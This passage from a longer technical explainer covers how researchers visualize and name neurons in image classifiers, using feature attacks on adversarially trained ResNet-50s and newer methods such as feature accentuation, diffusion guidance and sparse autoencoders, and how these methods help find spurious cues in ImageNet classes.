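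The photographs in the fourth row can be used to check the name. They show misclassified purses with low activation, so buckles should be missing, hidden or very small. If most of the photographs had large, clear buckles, the name would be wrong, no matter how many buckles the attack images contained. The rule is only a correlation, since the neuron belongs to the adversarially trained network and the errors to the standard one. Purses without a visible buckle may also differ from the others in other ways that make them hard to recognize.

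The names that Singla and colleagues chose for other neurons show how specific such readings can be. Some refer to parts of objects, such as the handle of a pitcher, the stitching on a baseball and the trigger of a rifle. Others refer to surroundings, such as greenery for monasteries and water for maillots, a kind of swimsuit. A neuron for table lamps is named "horizontal edge at bottom of table lamp", which is more exact than the name most people would choose from photographs alone.

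In other cases the pictures evidently did not show which property the neuron responds to. A neuron associated with lotion is named "fluffy cream color/texture", which leaves open whether it responds to the color or the texture. Another, associated with titi monkeys, is named "brown color, green background", which could mean that it responds to brown, to green or to the contrast between them. An attack can separate two properties only if it changes one noticeably more than the other. If the activation rises fastest when the image becomes both browner and greener, the attack image will have more of both.

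Looking at the same neuron with photographs from another class helps to check a reading. Neuron 404 appears twice in Barlow, once for images that a standard network labeled as French bulldogs and once for images that an adversarially trained network labeled as boxers. It was named "dog nose" both times. This modestly supports the reading because the photographs were of different breeds, but the same team chose both names and the two breeds have similar faces.

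### Starting from a photograph or from noise

A feature attack can use the same algorithm with noise as the seed. The robustness guide makes such a seed by adding random variations with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a uniform gray of 0.5. The result looks like a slightly grainy gray square.

For comparison, Fleuret's lecture handout *Optimizing inputs* gives a short program that starts from even fainter noise and takes 250 steps to maximize the class score for "paper towel". It also penalizes edges, which discourages the fine patterns that otherwise tend to fill such images. The program has no original image to stay close to, sets no radius, and doesn't clip the pixel values. It rescales them only at the end, to an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, to make a viewable picture, so the brightness and contrast of the finished image carry no information about the neuron.

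In the cougar example, comparing the feature attack image with the original photograph shows whether the neuron was responding to the wires or the cougar. An image made from noise might also have contained wire-like lines, but it would not have shown which of the two the neuron was responding to in that photograph.

A photograph also provides context. A curve on a gray background could be a tail, a rope or a handle, but it is easier to interpret when it is attached to a monkey. The photograph often already activates the neuron, so the ascent can strengthen existing features. Strengthening a faint wire can take fewer changes than drawing a new one.

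The setting can also influence the viewer. Someone who sees a curve attached to a monkey will probably call it a tail, even if the neuron would respond just as strongly to a rope. Noise and photographs of unrelated things don't suggest an answer like this. The attack images in Barlow and in Singla and Feizi's work all start from photographs, usually of a single class, that already activate the neuron strongly. Agreement among these images is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement Engstrom and colleagues found between images started from different photographs and from noise.

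## Why the method relies on adversarially trained networks

A feature attack on a standard network raises the neuron's activation but seldom gives a readable picture. Barlow and the later ImageNet studies avoid this problem by using an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so their pictures show neurons from a different network than the one an engineer usually wants to understand.

### Training on the worst nearby image

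Engstrom and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 labels 76.13% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.13% when an adversarial attack may change each photograph by a Euclidean length of up to 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a photograph, a change of this length alters each value by about 0.008, or two levels out of 255, which is too little to notice.

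Such attacks work because many tiny changes add up. A small change of length ε along the gradient raises an output by about ε times the gradient's length, so a network with longer gradients is easier to mislead.

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average of a loss L, which measures how far the network's class probabilities are from the correct label y:

θ* = arg min E[L(θ, x, y)]

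Here E stands for the average over the training photographs x. Adversarial training replaces each photograph with the worst image in a ball around it:

θ* = arg min E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)], with the maximum over all δ of length at most ε

For each batch of photographs, the training program runs an attack to find changes δ that raise the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. Engstrom and colleagues set ε to 3, the same radius as for Barlow's network, and used attacks of seven steps of length 0.5, starting from a random change. Each adjustment of the weights therefore takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. The attack only approximates the maximum loss, so the training does not guarantee correct labels everywhere in the ball.

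The robust network from Engstrom and colleagues is 35.16% accurate under attacks of length 3. On unaltered photographs, its accuracy is 57.90%, about 18 points below the standard network's.

### The same ascent in both kinds of network

Engstrom and colleagues maximized neuron activations in a standard and a robust ResNet-50 with the same settings: 200 steps of size 1, a radius of 1,000 and no regularization. In the standard network, the activations rose, but many of the final images still looked like the seed, and others contained only abstract patterns that people could not interpret. Only the robust network produced recognizable patterns that stayed the same from seed to seed.

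Engstrom and colleagues also made images for a standard VGG16, an older architecture known for comparatively good visualizations, and regularized them by applying random shifts and rotations during the optimization. These images looked better than unregularized ones but were still much harder to recognize than those from the robust network. Regularization also makes it difficult to tell which parts of an image come from the network and which come from the rule that favors natural-looking images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) proposes a newer way to get readable images without adversarial training and describes the images from existing methods as often unrecognizable.

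Engstrom and colleagues made their comparison by looking at the images. Most of their published examples come from networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". Engstrom and colleagues report nearly identical results for the full ImageNet.

Singla and colleagues made a smaller comparison of the robust and standard networks in the appendix to their paper on Barlow. They took the five classes on which the standard network made the most errors: water jug, horned viper, tiger cat, tape player and overskirt. For each class, they found the neuron in each network that best explained the errors, and made the usual pictures for both neurons. They judged the robust network's pictures to be significantly more interpretable.

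This is weak evidence on its own. The classes were not selected for their pictures, but there are only five, and the people who built the tool were the judges. The two neurons compared for a class may also respond to different things. For water jugs, neuron 1725 of one network is compared with neuron 1357 of the other, so part of the difference may come from what they detect. Singla and colleagues note that they ran no study with people on this question and encourage others to do so.

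*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes an optimization that varies a picture while preserving a unit's response to it. People recognized the resulting images significantly better when they came from a robust ResNet-50 than from its standard counterpart. The images are not feature attacks, but the result shows that the advantage of robust networks is not just an impression of the researchers who use them.

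### Matching a whole representation

A neuron's activation can rise without a visible change only if the network gives very different numbers to images that look alike. Engstrom and colleagues tested the reverse case, whether images that look different can get almost the same numbers. Let R(x) be the list of all 2,048 activations for an image x. They started from a photograph x₁ and looked for the change δ that makes its activations match those of an unrelated photograph x₂:

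minimize ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

In the standard network, the optimized image had nearly the same activations as x₂ but often still looked like x₁, the photograph the optimization started from. In the robust network, the optimized image came to resemble x₂ whatever the starting photograph, even when x₂ belonged to a class that was missing from the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this follows trivially from the training, which makes the network insensitive to small changes, by limiting how far the image could move from x₁. The image's activations in the robust network came close to those of x₂ only when the limit was far larger than the training radius of 3. Even under tight limits, when the match was still poor, some prominent features of x₂ appeared in the image.

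The experiment supports the use of robust networks for feature attacks because it suggests that their activations can't change much unless the visible content changes too. However, it concerns all 2,048 activations together. Two images whose activations all match can look alike even if no single neuron stands for anything a person could name.

### Why the gradients become readable

Engstrom and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that adversarial training forces the network to ignore changes of length 3, which people don't notice either, so the network has to rely on features closer to those that people use. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the images stay readable when an attack moves hundreds of times farther than a typical training step, well outside the range of changes covered in training.

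Suppose, as in the earlier example, that images have two pixels with brightness a and b. If a and b are equal in every real photograph, then two neurons with activations 2a − b and (a + b)/2 respond identically to all photographs, since both expressions equal a.

| | 2a − b | (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation when a = b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Largest rise for a change of length 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
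| Result of a long attack | one white pixel, one black | two white pixels |

Ordinary training uses only real photographs, so it does not favor either neuron, 2a − b or (a + b)/2. Attacking 2a − b produces an image unlike any photograph, while attacking (a + b)/2 produces an ordinary bright picture. Adversarial training favors (a + b)/2 because the same small change moves it only a third as much as it moves 2a − b.

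*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The gradients may therefore be unrelated to how the network handles photographs. Such arbitrary alterations are much harder in robust networks because the attack used in training follows the gradient.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) extend the idea to real images in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Perceptually aligned gradients are gradients that look meaningful to people. They treat natural images, which make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, as a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. In the two-pixel example, the manifold is the line a = b. Any small change to a photograph is the sum of a part along the manifold, which leads to other natural-looking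 images, and a part at right angles to it, which leads away from them.

They prove that a network's gradient lies mostly along the manifold exactly when the network is less sensitive to changes that lead off it. The reason is short. Small random noise u changes an output f by about ∇f · u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖², and the part due to off-manifold noise is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient at right angles to the manifold. The off-manifold share of the network's sensitivity is therefore

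‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

which is also the off-manifold share of the gradient. For 2a − b this share is 90%, and for (a + b)/2 it is zero.

The theorem only translates one property into the other. It doesn't explain why adversarial training, which penalizes sensitivity in every direction, should reduce it mainly off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold, because cats and dogs differ in those directions. Sensitivity off the manifold doesn't help the network classify the training photographs, so the network can lose it without becoming less accurate on them.

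Srinivas and colleagues checked this on small ResNets trained for various degrees of robustness on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, using another network to estimate the manifold. As robustness increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell, while sensitivity along it hardly changed at first. With further increases, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like those of a generative image model at an intermediate degree of robustness, so more robustness doesn't always make gradients more readable. They say they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to this pattern.

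The explanation has two further gaps when applied to feature attacks. The theorem covers only small changes around a photograph, but an attack takes many steps. The experiments also measured the gradients of class outputs, which combine the gradients of all 2,048 neurons and could be readable even if some of the individual gradients were not. We know from the attack images themselves that single neurons give readable pictures after many steps.

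Robustness may lead to readable gradients, and readable gradients may also lead to robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that class gradients correlate with the edges in an image at +0.56 in robust networks and −0.45 in standard ones. Training a network so that its gradients line up with edges also made it more robust. Srinivas and colleagues cite a similar result by Ganz and others, and mention that networks made robust by averaging over random noise also have readable gradients. Feature attacks might therefore work on networks that have readable gradients without adversarial training.

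### Accuracy and newer robust networks

The 18-point loss in Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 is large by current standards. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet networks published from 2019 to 2024 with standard networks of the same architecture. The robust networks were 8.5 points less accurate on average on unaltered photographs, and only one was more accurate, by 0.39 points. The ten most robust averaged 77.94% accuracy, slightly above the standard ResNet-50. All of these networks were trained against attacks that may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, so their robustness isn't directly comparable with that of a network trained at a Euclidean radius of 3.

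The newer networks still differ from people in how they categorize images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the strongest (71.0% to 79.7% accuracy). They used a generative model to make 1,008 images that two of the networks labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network predicted individual answers about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer among the other participants predicted them about 86% of the time.

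When two networks disagree and a person must pick one of their two labels, exactly one network matches the person's choice, so the four networks had to average about 50%, however good they were. The result does show that none of them was clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

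Reznik and colleagues also list evidence of a closer match. Images optimized on robust networks can shift people's judgments and the responses of cells in monkeys' visual cortex, and they control those cells more strongly than images optimized on standard networks do. The two kinds of finding are compatible because a neuron's amplified pattern can look like fur to a person even if the network and the person distinguish fur from grass differently. A name that fits the attack image may therefore not fit every photograph that activates the neuron.

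Researchers still often use robust networks to make readable changes to images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks for this purpose and cites the off-manifold explanation as one reason.

### More reliance on backgrounds

Two studies found that adversarially trained ResNets rely less on the object and more on the scenery than normally trained ones, even though their features are more human-like. One is *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, which included the noise test described earlier. The adversarially trained ResNets did worst in that test and also had some of the largest drops in accuracy when gray replaced the background. A general weakness of these networks is unlikely to be the reason, because all the networks had at least 90% accuracy on the ten classes in the study.

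Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found a smaller difference across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their score for how much a network depends on the object rather than its surroundings was 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for adversarially trained ones.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets. Ten were trained with a Euclidean radius, as in Barlow, and ten with a cap on the change to each pixel value. One test compared accuracy on objects placed on backgrounds from photographs of the same class with accuracy on objects placed on random backgrounds. Nine of the ten Euclidean networks and five of the ten capped ones lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than standard networks did. A ResNet-50 trained with a Euclidean radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared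 with 9.7% for the standard network. In another test, with land birds and water birds on matching or swapped backgrounds, all ten Euclidean networks and six of the capped ones lost more accuracy from the swap than standard networks did.

Their explanation uses a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of features. Suppose that a core feature, such as the shape of a bird, and a spurious one, such as water, always have the same value in the training data. Weights of 1 and 0 then give the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. An attack of Euclidean length ε can change the output by up to ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This length is 1 if the model uses only the core feature and about 0.71 if it uses both equally, so adversarial training favors using both. If the attack instead limits the change to each feature separately, its maximum effect depends on the sum of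 the weights' absolute values. This sum is 1 in both cases, so using both features no longer has an advantage. Moayeri and colleagues found that the advantage returns when the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones.

The arithmetic is the same as in the two-pixel example, with water in place of the second pixel. Spreading a response over everything that varies together may therefore explain both the readable pictures and the reliance on backgrounds. The off-manifold explanation is also consistent with this. Srinivas and colleagues point out that with many varied classes, the background can carry information about the label. A gradient that follows this information can be readable and still add water or grass to the image.

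Of the two studies that tested many radii, *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* found that the radius had little effect, while Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on backgrounds grew with the Euclidean radius. Networks trained with a cap on the change to each pixel value may be a better source of neurons. They relied less on backgrounds in Moayeri and colleagues' tests, and *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* reports that their invariant images were more interpretable overall than those from Euclidean training. Barlow and the ImageNet studies that followed it used Euclidean training.

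### A neuron from another network

Most image classifiers in use are standard networks, so the robust network usually serves as a stand-in for the network being explained. The robust network's neuron 1456 responds to buckles, but the standard network may not have a neuron for buckles or use buckles at all. This problem affects only the attack images, which require the robust network. Anyone with access to the standard network can make heatmaps from its own grids.

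Singla and colleagues' results indicate how well the stand-in's neurons describe another network's errors. For each ImageNet class, they looked for a rule based on a single robust neuron, like the one for purses and buckles. They counted a rule as valid if its group had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class's and contained more than 20% of the errors. When they grouped photographs by correct label, they found valid rules for 97.7% of classes for the robust network's own errors and 59.6% for the standard network's. When they grouped photographs by predicted label, the figures were 78.7% and 21.1%.

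Some of the difference may arise because the robust network makes more errors, but Singla and colleagues found that their explanations worked better for it even at similar error rates. With rules that combine up to three neurons, the gap disappeared for photographs grouped by correct label (89.9% and 90.0%) but not for those grouped by predicted label (80.4% and 64.9%). The robust neurons pick up attributes that matter for the standard network's errors, but they fit their own network better.

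Singla, Moayeri and Feizi describe the neurons of robust networks as detectors of visual attributes. If a robust neuron responds to wires and helps to predict "cougar", many photographs labeled "cougar" probably contain wires. Any network trained on those photographs could have learned to use the wires, but a robust network relies more on backgrounds, so it might use them when a standard network does not. Whether a deployed network uses the wires has to be tested on that network directly, for example by adding noise to the wires and measuring how much its accuracy falls.

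## Amplifying neurons in networks without adversarial training

Attacking a standard network's own neurons would remove the need for a robust stand-in, but *Feature Accentuation* describes two ways a plain attack on such a network fails. If the change to the image is only weakly limited, unnatural patterns spread across the whole image. If it is tightly limited, the activation rises but the change is invisible, as in an ordinary adversarial attack. An intermediate limit controls the size of the change but not which patterns appear, so a readable image needs some further restriction.

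### Feature accentuation

The method in *Feature Accentuation* gets by without a second network. Most of its tests use InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. It starts from a photograph x₀ and looks for the list of numbers z that maximizes

average over τ of [ a(τ(x)) − λ ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖ ], where x = F⁻¹(z)

Here a is the activation to raise, which can be that of a neuron or a class, or any weighted sum of the activations in a layer. F⁻¹ builds the image x from z, τ is a random crop with added noise, h is the list of activations in an early layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

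F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds an image by adding up striped wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Any image can be built this way, and z lists the strength and position of each wave. The optimization changes these numbers instead of the pixels, and each wave has a fixed weight, which is larger for broad waves. If a fine wave has a tenth of the weight of a broad one, the same change in z alters the image only a tenth as much. Fine noise therefore builds up slowly, while broad shapes appear early. Optimizing the pixels directly tended to produce adversarial noise. MACO, an older technique that keeps the strengths of the waves fixed and changes only their positions, gave slightly noisier images with less contrast.

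At each of 100 steps, the program makes 16 random crops, ranging from 5% to 99% of the image's size, adds a little noise to each, and averages the objective over them. A pattern that raises the activation only when every pixel is exactly in place contributes little to this average, because cropping shifts and enlarges it and the noise blurs it. Small crops make the details sharper, but if all the crops are small, tiny hallucinated objects appear.

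The penalty serves the purpose that the radius was meant to serve in a feature attack. It measures the distance between each crop of the new image and the same crop of the photograph, using an early layer of the network instead of pixels. The paper's appendix explains this choice with an example of three images. Two are uniform gray, with values of 0.50 and 0.52, and the third has stripes that alternate between those values. With 150,528 values per image, the two uniform images are 7.8 apart, but the striped image is only 5.5 from either of them because half of its values match. The striped image is therefore the least unusual of the three by pixel distance, although a person would see it as the odd one out. A penalty on pixel distance is small for faint patterns, so the optimization spreads them over the background. Early layers respond strongly to edges, which makes the penalty for faint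 stripes large when distance is measured there.

A late layer constrains the image too little. Its activations stay the same under many visible changes, so the optimization can distort the picture with little penalty. The strength λ also needs tuning. If it is close to zero, new features appear all over the image, and if it is very large, the image stays indistinguishable from the photograph.

An engineer can find useful values of λ without looking at images. This involves measuring the final image's distance from the photograph in the early layer, first with a tiny λ and then with a huge one, and searching for a λ that gives a distance in between. In a test with 50 photographs, the range of useful values differed between InceptionV1 and VGG11 but varied much less from photograph to photograph, so an engineer can set λ once for each network. The step size also needs care, because steps that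 work when starting from noise can move the image so far from the photograph that it never gets close again.

### The opacity mask

Optimizing the objective can add something to a photograph that the network did not detect in the original, such as a school bus in a picture of an iguana. The last step of feature accentuation therefore uses a heatmap as an opacity mask to hide the altered image wherever the original photograph did not activate the neuron.

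To set a common scale for all photographs, the user picks two percentiles of the heatmap values across a large set of natural images. If P₁ and P₂ are the values at these percentiles, a heatmap value u gets the opacity

(u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁)

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. For neurons in convolutional layers, the heatmap is just the activation map.

The mask also keeps a region visible if it already shows the neuron's preferred pattern. The optimization may leave such a region looking the same, so without the mask a viewer could think the neuron ignores it.

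The paper applies the method to misclassified photographs by amplifying the wrong class. In one, the network labeled a barber shop as a truck, and the amplified image suggests that the network mistook a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side. In another, it labeled an archery scene as a chainsaw, apparently because the arrows' orange tips resembled a handle and their gray shafts resembled a blade. These readings are plausible, but nobody tested them by removing the curtain or the arrows.

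The images depend on what the network has learned. When the experimenters replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the images no longer moved toward the chosen bird species. The paper also reports that accentuated images pass through the network much as photographs do, and that they helped people predict activations slightly better. It notes that the penalty may hinder the search for spurious cues, since showing such a cue clearly can require changing the photograph a lot.

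### A different backward pass

The noise in a plain attack may come partly from the gradient itself. Many layers replace negative values with zero, which blocks the gradient there, even for values just below zero. A tiny change in the image can therefore switch whole parts of the gradient on or off. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) keeps the plain ascent and changes only how its direction is computed. The method lets about half of the signal through at zero and gradually less for lower values, without changing the network's activations or predictions.

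With a standard ResNet-50, a VGG network and a vision transformer, ten steps in this softened direction produced sharp, recognizable changes, while ten ordinary gradient steps produced mostly noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues used no penalty, crops or image model. They also measured infidelity, the error in predicting how a class score changes when parts of the image change. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's average infidelity was 29.5 with gradient ascent and 5.4 with the softened direction.

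So a standard network can yield readable images without any rule about what images should look like. However, the softened direction includes signals that the network blocked for the original photograph, so some of what appears may not have contributed to the network's response. In one set of examples, ostrich necks and beaks appear in photographs without ostriches. The experiments cover only class scores, and Satkiewicz and colleagues leave hidden-layer neurons to future work.

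### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

Another way to keep an image natural is to use a network that has learned what photographs look like, such as a diffusion model, which removes noise from images. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, it produces a new, natural-looking picture. A second network can guide this process by pushing the picture toward a higher activation or class score after each step.

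Researchers first used this kind of guidance on ImageNet classifiers to make visual counterfactuals, which are realistic pictures that show how a photograph would have to change for a classifier to give it another label. The method in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to the photograph, but only up to the halfway point, so that its layout survives. It then removes the noise in 100 steps. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished picture, and the classifier evaluates this prediction because it was not trained on noisy images. The method then moves the picture toward the new class and also back toward the photograph. It measures the distance to the photograph by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which favors changing a few places a lot over changing everything a little.

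With a standard classifier, this still produced almost no visible change. A model of natural images does not by itself prevent an adversarial attack, because a natural photograph with an invisible perturbation still looks natural. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a robust classifier. Their program computes both classifiers' gradients for the new class. If the robust gradient points more than 30° away from the standard one, the program rotates it toward the standard one until the angle is 30°. A small step in this direction still raises the standard classifier's score 87% (the cosine of 30°) as much as an equally long step along its own gradient would.

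*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that without this correction, standard classifiers still assigned the images to the new class, but the images did not show it. The method therefore works for standard classifiers only with the help of an adversarially trained one.

In a user study, 20 participants judged the changes meaningful in 62.0% of the pictures, compared with 48.4% for a method that alters the pixels directly and 38.7% for an older diffusion method. The study used only a robust ResNet-50 because the pixel method works only on robust networks. For standard classifiers, the evidence is mainly example pictures. *DiG-IN* (2023) later extended diffusion guidance to single neurons and to any classifier with a computable gradient.

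### Matching the statistics of real images

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, makes a new image whose activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images. The real images are the crops of training photographs that most activate the neuron or, when the method visualizes a class, random photographs of that class. VITAL doesn't use a generative model or maximize the activation.

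Suppose a grid in one of these layers has only four cells. In the real images, their values, sorted by size, are typically 0, 0, 1 and 5, because the pattern the grid detects appears once. An optimized image that repeats the pattern everywhere might have 4, 4, 5 and 5. VITAL subtracts the sorted lists, squares the differences and averages them:

(4² + 4² + 4² + 0²) / 4 = 12

Gradient steps then lower this error. Only the sorted values count, so an image with the values 5, 0, 0 and 1 has an error of zero. The pattern can therefore appear anywhere in the image but shouldn't appear four times. Ordinary activation maximization doesn't limit repetition and often fills the image with copies of the pattern.

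Matching alone would also reproduce things that accompany the neuron's preferred pattern. If most photographs of a beak contain grass, the generated image will contain grass too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the neuron's response, so grass that contributes nothing has no influence on the match.

Görgün and colleagues made images for ImageNet classes and gave them to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. The table shows how often CLIP classified them correctly. "Fourier" means activation maximization with the same wave description as feature accentuation.

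| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer (ViT-L-32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 63.5% | 56.0% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 7.2% | 17.5% |
| Fourier | 6.7% | 2.8% | 10.3% |

In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's images better than the other methods' images, and the descriptions they gave of VITAL's images in their own words were closer to the correct class.

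These results show that the images are easy to recognize, but they are weaker evidence about the network, because VITAL takes its target statistics from photographs of the same class that CLIP and the participants had to recognize. The low Fourier figures suggest that feature accentuation may work poorly on newer networks, although they come from images that weren't started from a photograph or penalized for departing from it. VITAL also can't directly replace a feature attack, because it makes a typical image for a neuron and doesn't show what the neuron responded to in a particular photograph.

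### Typical images instead of the most activating one

EnergyDPS, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced, combines a diffusion model with a different aim. An image with the highest possible activation may be very unusual, even for the neuron. EnergyDPS instead draws images at random with probabilities

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

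where p(x) is the probability of image x under the diffusion model, s(x) is the activation, and β sets the strength of the guidance. With β = 1, an image with activation 3 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to an image with activation 1 as it was before. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all ways of drawing images that reach a given average activation, this one departs least from p. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In practice, the program removes noise step by step and adds the gradient of the activation for the predicted finished picture, so the images follow the formula only approximately.

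The tests amplified combinations of neurons, instead of single ones, in DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. For 100 combinations, four people rated how clearly sets of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. The average rating was about 2.9 for EnergyDPS, 2.0 for MACO and 1.8 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through a text prompt. All four preferred EnergyDPS, but its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 points for one person to 2.55 for another, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

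Varying β shows responses that an attack with a single strength can miss. For one combination, images with moderate activation showed green surfaces and white lines, as on a tennis court. At high activation, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the high-activation images would call the combination a tennis ball detector and overlook its response to the court.

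### Details the classifier never used

The main objection to generative models is that they may add details of their own. Görgün and colleagues argue that with earlier methods of this kind, viewers can't tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generative model. Suppose a classifier recognizes leopards only by their spots. Guidance toward "leopard" adds spots, but the diffusion model may also draw whiskers and a long tail because it has learned that they usually accompany spotted fur. The viewer then wrongly concludes that the classifier uses the whole animal to recognize leopards.

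The choice of diffusion model affects the result. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on faces, one automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They conclude that the images must be interpreted relative to the diffusion model used to make them.

Augustin and colleagues reply that their diffusion model was trained without class labels, so everything specific to the new class has to come from the classifier. Without labels, the diffusion model can't generate a leopard simply because it was given the word "leopard". But it can still learn from unlabeled photographs that spots and whiskers go together, so the problem remains. A robust classifier also partly guides their method and may add details too.

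Zhou and colleagues found that stronger guidance moves the images steadily farther from those the diffusion model makes on its own. The network under study therefore clearly influences the images, but this finding does not separate its contribution from the diffusion model's in any one image. As with the cougar's wires, painting out the whiskers would show whether they matter. Comparing two classifiers is easier, because if both use the same diffusion model, photograph and random noise, any difference between the two images must come from the classifiers.

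Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their image model favors natural-looking explanations and may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Standard networks do respond to such patterns, which is why adversarial examples work. Feature accentuation has the same limitation to some extent, because its waves and crops suppress fine noise whether or not the neuron responds to it. An image made readable by these restrictions shows one thing that activates the neuron, but patterns that people can't recognize may activate it just as strongly.

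### Directions from sparse autoencoders

None of these methods helps if the neuron itself stands for several unrelated things, like the GoogLeNet neuron for cat faces and cars. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a set of directions, each a fixed combination of neurons, while using only a few of them for any one image. A common training objective is

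minimize ‖a − â‖² + λ₁ Σₖ |sₖ|

where a is the list of activations, â is the rebuilt list, and sₖ is the strength of direction k. The second term pushes most of the strengths toward zero.

A program for amplifying neurons needs hardly any change to amplify directions if each direction's strength is a weighted sum of the activations, as a class score is.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, optimized images to amplify directions that an autoencoder found in a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten ImageNet classes. The autoencoder used the 512 activations of the layer before the class scores. The optimization started from noise, penalized large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, and shifted, scaled and rotated the image at random. For one direction, circles appeared first and then the dimpled surface of golf balls. In Flovik's heatmaps for a photograph of a golf ball, one direction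 responded to the ball's surface and two others to different parts of the club.

To test whether the network uses these directions, Flovik then weakened the connections between the neurons involved and the class scores. Weakening the main direction for churches reduced the accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes. This is stronger evidence than a picture, which can't show whether a unit matters for the label. But with only ten classes, the main direction for a class may represent little more than the class itself. On a dataset with 100 classes, more of the directions were used for several classes.

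Zhou and colleagues compared directions with neurons more directly by using EnergyDPS to make images for 100 randomly chosen directions and 100 randomly chosen neurons of DINOv3. GPT-5.4 rated each set of images from 1 to 4. The directions averaged 2.90, with 74% passing a threshold of 2.5, while the neurons averaged 2.24, with 28% passing. The difference is large, but only one AI model rated the images. The neurons also came from a standard network, so the result doesn't show that the neurons of Barlow's robust ResNet-50 are equally hard to read.

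*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one set of directions for several networks. It then amplifies the same direction separately in each network, which produces one image per network for what should be the same concept. This could help show whether a concept that is readable in a robust network, such as buckles, has a counterpart in a standard one.

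## Finding misleading cues in ImageNet classes

Fingers often appear in photographs of adhesive bandages, but they aren't part of a bandage. Researchers call this kind of cue spurious, and they call a cue that is part of the object a core cue. Two workflows use feature attacks to find cues that a classifier relies on too much. Barlow starts from the classifier's errors, while Salient ImageNet starts from the neurons that contribute most to a class score.

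### Starting from the errors

An engineer gives Barlow a group of photographs and a record of which ones the classifier got wrong. For the class "purse", grouping photographs by correct label shows the purses that the classifier fails to recognize, and grouping them by predicted label shows the other things that it mislabels as purses.

The program runs the photographs through the robust ResNet-50 and keeps the 20 neurons whose activations have the highest mutual information with whether the classifier errs. It then builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the photographs by whether a neuron's activation is above a threshold. The tree has at most three levels, so a short rule describes each final group, or leaf.

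Singla and colleagues describe a leaf by its error rate (the share of its photographs that the classifier misclassifies) and its error coverage (the share of all errors that fall in it). They rank leaves by the product of the two, which avoids favoring a leaf with only three photographs, all misclassified, or a huge leaf with an ordinary error rate.

The tree for purses has a single split, which gives the rule for neuron 1456, the "buckle" neuron. About 47% of purses fall below the threshold (0.6409 × 0.3085 / 0.4179), calculated from the rule's share of the errors (64.09%), the error rate for all purses (30.85%) and the rule's error rate (41.79%). The table applies this percentage to a class of 1,300 photographs, the usual number in ImageNet.

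| | Activation below 0.3641 | Activation of 0.3641 or more | All purses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 615 | 685 | 1,300 |
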